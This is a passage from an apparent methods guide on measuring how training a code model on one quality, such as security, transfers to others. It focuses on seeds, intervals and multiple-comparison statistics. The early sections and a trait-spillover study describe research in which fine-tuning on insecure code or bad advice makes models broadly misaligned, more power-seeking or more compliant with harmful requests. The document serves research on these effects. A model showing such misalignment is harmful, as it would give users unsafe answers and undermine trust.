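Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. They mixed secure with insecure code, and correct with subtly incorrect health advice. The share needed to cause mild misalignment in GPT-4o depended on the domain. With health advice, 25% incorrect examples was enough, but with code it took 75% insecure examples.

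Training on a mixture with 25% insecure code also differs from training on its 1,500 insecure examples alone, because the other 4,500 examples counteract them. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. Only 35 training steps, with four examples each, removed almost all of the misalignment.

The researchers also tracked an internal feature they associate with a "toxic persona". It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. That score counts only answers bad enough to cross a threshold, which can make a gradual change look sudden. Counting maintainability problems would show small changes better than classifying each program as maintainable or not.

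The test prompt can also make a curve look flat. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. It found that misalignment rose with the share of insecure code when the test used a coding prompt, but stayed low without that prompt.

### Training loss and learning rate

If achieved gain were a perfect measure of the training dose, two runs that had learned the task equally well would also show the same broader effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* using training loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the training answers. In most cases, misalignment increased as the loss fell.

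They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs of runs where one had both lower loss and better alignment than the other. With 24 test questions, the largest alignment gap in such a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points. The large gaps were mostly noise from the small question set, and no schedule produced a clearly better result at the same loss. The test covered only one model and one dataset.

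An experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* seems to suggest the opposite. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default preserved 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-coding task but removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Two runs with almost the same achieved gain therefore had very different broader effects.

Both results can be true if the loss keeps falling after the task score has nearly reached its maximum. The default learning rate may have pushed GPT-4o well past that point. The researchers had no access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so this explanation is untested. A team that compares arms at the same security gain should also compare their training losses, if the arms train on the same data with the same loss function.

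### What a rising curve can't prove

Drift and leaks can grow with training, so a held-out quality that improves steadily with more security training may not be improving because of transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones also caused it, to a lesser degree. A curve from the downvoted answers alone would have included an effect that the upvoted answers also produced.

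Differences in response length can also distort the curve. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), length differences between the datasets largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately. The pattern changed once the researchers evened out the lengths.

A matched arm at every size removes drift that both arms share, but not a leak that occurs only in the security data. To test for such a leak, the team can vary the amount of leaked material while keeping the number of security examples fixed. Suppose an audit of the 4,000 examples in the invented series finds 200 fixes in which the editor also improved variable names. The team trains two more arms, one after redoing 100 of these fixes as minimal edits and one after redoing all 200. Security reaches 85% in every arm.

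| Fixes with better names | Estimated transfer (problems per thousand lines) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.6 |

In this case, 1.4 of the 2.0 points came from the leaked names, even though the original curve rose smoothly with the number of security examples. The remaining 0.6 could be transfer or the effect of a leak that the audit missed. Repeating the 250- and 1,000-example runs with the cleaned data would show whether that remainder also grows with training.

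## Estimating transfer and deciding what it means

The estimates of transfer in the invented series, such as 2.0 fewer problems per thousand lines, had no margin of error. If the team trained both arms again with new random seeds, it might get 2.6 or 0.4. Before deciding what an estimate means, the team has to know how much it varies and how it compares with the gain in security.

### The estimate

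If m(arm) is an arm's average score on a held-out quality, the transfer estimate used so far is

T = [m(trained) − m(start)] − [m(control) − m(start)] = m(trained) − m(control)

The starting score cancels because both arms start from the same model. The same subtraction for security gives the net trained gain, G. The team should always report T and G together, because a small T means little if the training barely changed security.

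To compare qualities with different units, the team divides each change in score by the standard deviation of that score across the starting model's programs. In this invented example, higher scores are better for both qualities.

| Quality | Change in trained arm | Change in matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +1.20 | +0.10 | 1.10 |
| Maintainability | +0.30 | +0.18 | 0.12 |

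The transfer estimate is 0.12 standard deviations, which is 0.11 of the net gain in security. Without the control, this ratio would be 0.30 / 1.20 = 0.25, more than twice as large.

The ratio also depends on how precisely each quality is measured. Random errors in a maintainability score increase its standard deviation, so the same real improvement equals fewer standard deviations. If half the variance in the score is error, a true effect of 0.17 standard deviations appears as 0.12. The team should therefore report the original units too, and shouldn't conclude that security training helps maintainability more than efficiency just because one ratio is higher.

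### Training each quality in turn

An experiment that trains only on security fills one row of a matrix. To fill the whole matrix, the team trains on each quality in turn and measures all of them each time. All entries below are invented, and each is a difference from that row's control.

| Trained quality | Security | Maintainability | Efficiency | Model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | **1.10** | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
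| Maintainability | 0.03 | **0.90** | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Efficiency | −0.02 | −0.20 | **0.60** | 0.00 |
| Model's own tests | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.02 | **0.80** |

Only a few off-diagonal entries are clearly above zero, and efficiency training makes code harder to maintain. If training on any quality strengthened a general disposition towards good code, most off-diagonal entries would be positive. The maintainability column also varies more than the efficiency column, so maintainability may be easier to change.

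The matrix takes 40 training runs, compared with 10 for the security row alone, because each of the four qualities needs a trained arm and a matched control, with five seeds per arm.

### A matrix of 24 traits

The most complete matrix of this kind covers general behaviour instead of code. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. They used four methods: a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and GRPO with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but applied all four methods only to Qwen3.5-9B. Each combination of trait, method and model had a single run.

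After each run, a judge model scored answers for all 24 traits from 0 to 100. The "spillover" from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = z_B(after strengthening A) − z_B(before)

z_B = (1/σ_B) × average over test prompts of logit((s + 0.5) / 101)

where s is the judge's score for trait B, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and σ_B is the standard deviation of the logits for that trait. The logit stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 98 counts slightly more than a rise from 50 to 80.

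Some traits are hard to separate in a test question, so Hunter and colleagues also scored every reference answer on all the other traits. They removed questions whose answers differed strongly on more than one unintended trait, had a model rewrite them, and generated new ones to fill the gaps. They acknowledge that their training data never isolated a single trait, so some spillover may come from the example answers rather than from how the model generalizes. Filtering by score also changes which examples of a trait the model sees, the same weakness described earlier for code.

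The researchers excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the intended trait had hardly changed. Across the other 216 runs and 21 successful runs that weakened a trait, the average change in the other traits was a median of 0.27 times the change in the intended one. The same ratio shouldn't be expected for code quality, because the calculation ignores whether a trait went up or down, so random noise adds to the ratio instead of cancelling out. The calculation also compares each model with its own starting point, so the ratio is more comparable to the 0.25 in the invented example than to the 0.11 that remains after subtracting the control.

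The spillover depended strongly on the training method. The rank correlation between spillover from fine-tuning and spillover from GRPO was only 0.42. Fine-tuning spillover was more consistent between models, with a correlation of 0.71, though this may be partly because all three models learned from the same example answers. Still, a team that finds transfer after training on secure examples shouldn't assume that a security reward would produce it too.

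The team also can't infer transfer in one direction from transfer in the other. If spillover were symmetric, strengthening A would change B as much as strengthening B changes A. Predictions based on symmetry correlated with the results at only 0.18 for fine-tuning, compared with 0.56 for GRPO. For example, training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Security training could similarly improve maintainability even if maintainability training did nothing for security.

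The effects of a system prompt that asked for a trait predicted the spillover from fine-tuning fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58. A team could therefore run a pilot before training by asking the model for secure code and measuring what else changes. The pilot can help the team choose the held-out qualities, but it can't replace the training runs, and nobody has tested whether the correlation is as high for code.

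### Drift and the model that wrote the data

Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of each model on data that resembled the trait datasets but targeted no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the trait shifts from this neutral training were about half the size of typical spillover.

They estimated drift in another way by averaging the change in a trait across all the runs that targeted other traits. This average predicted fine-tuning spillover with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.34 for the neutral training. The two estimates of drift can differ greatly in size:

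| Change in Qwen3.5-9B | Average over runs targeting other traits | Neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Fine-tuning may partly undo the model's earlier training as an assistant. Across the 24 traits, the average changes correlated at 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B and its base version. The correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers accounted for each trait's starting level, so a general pull towards the middle of the scale doesn't fully explain it.

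For code quality, subtracting the average over other trained qualities could remove the effect the team wants to find. Suppose a general disposition exists and training on any quality raises maintainability by 0.30. The average over the other rows is then also 0.30, and the subtraction leaves zero. Subtracting the matched-data arm avoids this problem because that arm targets no quality, though it can underestimate drift. The team can report both subtractions and, if the results conflict, add the unrelated-skill arm described earlier.

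The model that writes the training data also matters. In an experiment on an earlier version of their dataset, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from three other models that had not been asked to show any trait. Llama tended to move towards the traits of the model that wrote its data. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but only 0.38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance. This is another reason to have the same editor write the fixes and the placebo edits.

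### An interval from five seeds

The estimate of 0.12 in the invented example is an average over five seeds. For each seed, the team trained both arms with the same random choices, including the order of requests, then subtracted the control's maintainability score from the trained arm's. The five differences are 0.05, 0.20, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.03.

Their standard deviation is 0.086, so the standard error of the mean is 0.086 / √5 = 0.039. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96:

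0.12 ± 2.78 × 0.039, or about 0.01 to 0.23

This is some evidence of transfer, but the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

Using the same seeds in both arms can make the interval narrower. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) trained GPT-2 to strengthen or weaken a preference between sentence patterns, and reports results for each of five seeds, including for a control. The strengthened models gained 0.73 on average and the controls 0.03. Subtracting each control's gain from that of the strengthened model with the same seed gives differences with a standard deviation of 0.061, compared with 0.079 if the two arms are treated as unrelated. Five seeds are too few to be sure of the benefit, but pairing takes no extra work if the team plans for it.

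Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed to detect it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three training runs that differed only in their seed varied by 7.7 percentage points in accuracy, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe it tested. By the paper's estimate, detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

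Some measurements vary much more between seeds than others. In those three runs, the model always reasoned in Greek, but the rate of one kind of fallback ranged from 3% to 41%. A team can't conclude from steady security scores that its maintainability scores are steady too.

A single seed can also produce a convincing dose curve by chance. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) trained a model on four dataset sizes. With one seed, the error rate fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the data grew. With three new seeds, the average error was about 0.040 at every size. The apparent benefit of more data came from 14 test items.

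Large effects are less sensitive to the choice of seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times on the same data. The seed mattered most for a small Llama model, which scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, but every fine-tuned model was clearly more harmful than its base model. If security training improved maintainability by as much as fine-tuning increased harmfulness here, two or three seeds might be enough to detect it.

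Variation across seeds reflects only the steps the team repeats. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the seed of one method's final stage but started every run from the same earlier training, and it warns that the results don't capture variation in the full process. In the security experiment, five seeds on one set of 4,000 fixes don't show what would happen with another set. The team could draw a different sample of fixes and placebo edits for each seed, so that the interval also reflects the choice of examples.

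### Variation across tasks

The interval from 0.01 to 0.23 also treats the test tasks as fixed. It estimates what would happen if the team trained new models and tested them on the same date parsers and other programs. But the result might depend on a few unusual tasks, and training with more seeds wouldn't reveal this.

If the team trains K pairs of models and tests them on N tasks, the uncertainty of the average is roughly

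Var(T) = σ²_seed / K + σ²_task / N + σ²_rest / (KN)

Here σ²_seed measures how much the transfer estimate varies between training runs, σ²_task measures how much it varies between tasks, and σ²_rest covers all other variation, including the randomness in generating each program. Adding tasks reduces the last two terms but not the first, because the team still has only five pairs of trained models.

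The team can estimate the variation across tasks with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the tasks with replacement and recalculates the average. Each draw should keep the two arms' results on a task together. If this gives a standard error of 0.05 in the invented example, combining it with the 0.039 from seeds widens the interval to about −0.01 to 0.25, so the team can no longer rule out zero for new seeds and new tasks.

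Kadam reports how precise several code benchmarks are when one technique is compared with best-of-n sampling. The half-width is the distance from the estimate to either end of its 95% interval, calculated by bootstrapping over tasks. These are the values for Gemma 4 31B:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Tasks | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Programs both working and secure | 119 | ±7.4 points |
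| BaxBench | Back-end programs both working and secure | 392 | ±3.8 points |
| EvalPerf | Efficiency, by processor instructions | 121 | ±3.5 points |

With CWEval, a team could easily miss an effect as small as SafeCoder's average gain of 1.6 points on withheld vulnerability classes. The half-width of the confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to 1.6 points would take about 2,500 tasks. Even then, the team would detect a true effect of 1.6 points only about half the time. A drop of more than 50 points, like the one Del Pinal and colleagues found for harmful answers, would be obvious on any of these benchmarks.

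Kadam ran every configuration three times, and the standard deviation between runs was typically only 0.39 of the half-width. Seven of the ten main techniques involve no training, so the repeated runs mostly measure randomness in generating programs. They are therefore only weak evidence that tasks matter more than training seeds, and a held-out experiment needs its own measurement of variation between training runs.

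### Testing several qualities

Each of the team's three held-out qualities is another chance to find an effect that isn't there. If none of them really changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Testing all 12 off-diagonal entries of the four-quality matrix raises that chance to 46%.

In Kadam's comparison of 66 techniques, one technique beat best-of-n sampling on its main target by more than the 95% interval. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons, so the result is not evidence that the technique is better.

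The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For three qualities, each interval has a confidence level of 98.3% instead of 95%. With five seeds, the interval extends 3.96 standard errors on each side, or from about −0.03 to 0.27 for maintainability. This range includes zero, so the evidence of transfer to maintainability is not statistically significant after the correction.

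For a large matrix, Bonferroni makes small effects very hard to find. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. Kadam applied it to 1,272 comparisons with a limit of 5%, and 494 of the 536 significant differences remained. The procedure suits a broad search for possible links between qualities, but the team should test the most interesting link again with new training runs.

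The team can also name one main outcome before training, such as maintainability on tasks without security content. That outcome then needs no correction for multiple comparisons, while the other qualities remain exploratory. The team also has to choose one dataset size for the main outcome in advance, since testing three qualities at three sizes gives nine chances for a false positive.

### When a small effect counts as no transfer

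An interval that includes zero does not show that nothing transferred, because it may also include a large benefit. To claim that transfer is absent or negligible, the team has to define an equivalence margin, the largest effect it would still call negligible.

The margin should be based on a practical decision. In the invented matrix, training maintainability directly raises it by 0.90. If security training raises maintainability by less than about a ninth of that, a developer would probably still train maintainability separately, so the team sets the margin at 0.10 before the experiment.

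It then tests whether the effect is above −0.10 and whether it is below +0.10, each at the 5% level. Both tests pass if the 90% interval lies entirely between those limits. The table applies this to the three held-out qualities, using invented numbers and five seeds.

| Held-out quality | Estimate | Standard error | 98.3% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 0.12 | 0.039 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.20 | Undecided |
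| Efficiency | 0.01 | 0.025 | −0.09 to 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.06 | Negligible |
| Model's own tests | 0.02 | 0.090 | −0.34 to 0.38 | −0.17 to 0.21 | Undecided |

Efficiency and test thoroughness have almost the same estimate, but only efficiency supports a claim of no meaningful transfer. The test thoroughness scores vary too much to support it, so the team needs more seeds or a better way to measure thoroughness. If the team wants to be able to make this claim about any one of the three qualities, it should correct these intervals for multiple comparisons as well. Efficiency would still support the claim, with a corrected interval of about −0.07 to 0.09.

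The claim applies only to this model, dose and set of tasks, and only if efficiency does improve in the all-dimensions arm.

### From the results to the next run

The decision table lists common patterns of results. "Rises" means the interval excludes zero after correction, and "unchanged" means it includes zero. More than one row can apply.

| Result | Explanations that remain | Next run |
|---|---|---|
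| Security does not rise beyond the control | The dose is too small, or the data or grader don't teach security | Fix the security training before testing for transfer |
| Maintainability rises equally in the trained and matched arms | Drift, or good habits present in both datasets | Rebuild both datasets from the starting model's programs |
| Maintainability rises equally with a security reward and a correctness-only reward | Practice at writing working code | Shuffle security scores among working programs and compare again |
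| Maintainability rises only on tasks that need a security fix | Narrow skill or mechanical overlap | Test withheld vulnerability classes and compare the change with the predicted overlap |
| Maintainability rises only on prompts like those used in training | A pattern tied to context | Train on varied prompts and test plain requests |
| Only maintainability rises, including on date parsers | A leak, the reward's selection effect, or a specific link with security | Clean the data, or compare rewards only among programs of similar maintainability |
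| Several qualities rise beyond every control, on unrelated tasks and new prompts | A general disposition, a broad leak or better general capability | Repeat with fixes from another source and with another base model |
| Maintainability falls on tasks without security content | Damage from training, a leak in the other direction or a real trade-off | Try a smaller dose and check the grader with planted edits |
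| A quality is unchanged and its interval lies within the margin, while it rises in the all-dimensions arm | Any transfer is negligible at this dose | Try a larger dose or model |
| A quality is unchanged but its interval extends beyond the margin | No transfer, or transfer that the experiment could not measure | Add seeds or tasks, depending on which contributes more uncertainty |
| A quality is unchanged in every arm, including the all-dimensions arm | A ceiling, a coarse instrument or too little training | Use harder tasks or a better instrument |

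The data or rewards in the all-dimensions arm may produce a change much larger than any plausible transfer, and an instrument that detects a gain of 0.90 may still miss one of 0.12. The team can check the instrument's sensitivity to small gains by mixing a small share of maintainability examples into the matched data, just enough to raise maintainability by about 0.10.

General capability is hard to rule out as the explanation in the row where several qualities rise. The team can compare the trained arm with a correctness-only arm that solves about as many new problems. If the trained arm's code is still easier to maintain, better problem-solving alone is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because the two arms may have improved on different kinds of problem.

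In the invented example, maintainability falls into the undecided row. It is better to fix the number of new seeds in advance than to add them one at a time until the interval excludes zero, because repeated checking makes a false positive more likely. The team should also name maintainability as the only main outcome in advance. If the true effect is 0.12 and the differences vary as much as before, about seven new pairs of runs give an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero. Testing all three qualities with the Bonferroni correction would take about nine. However, the estimate of 0.12 is uncertain, and it is probably too high if the team became interested in maintainability because it had the largest result. In that case, the team should plan more runs.
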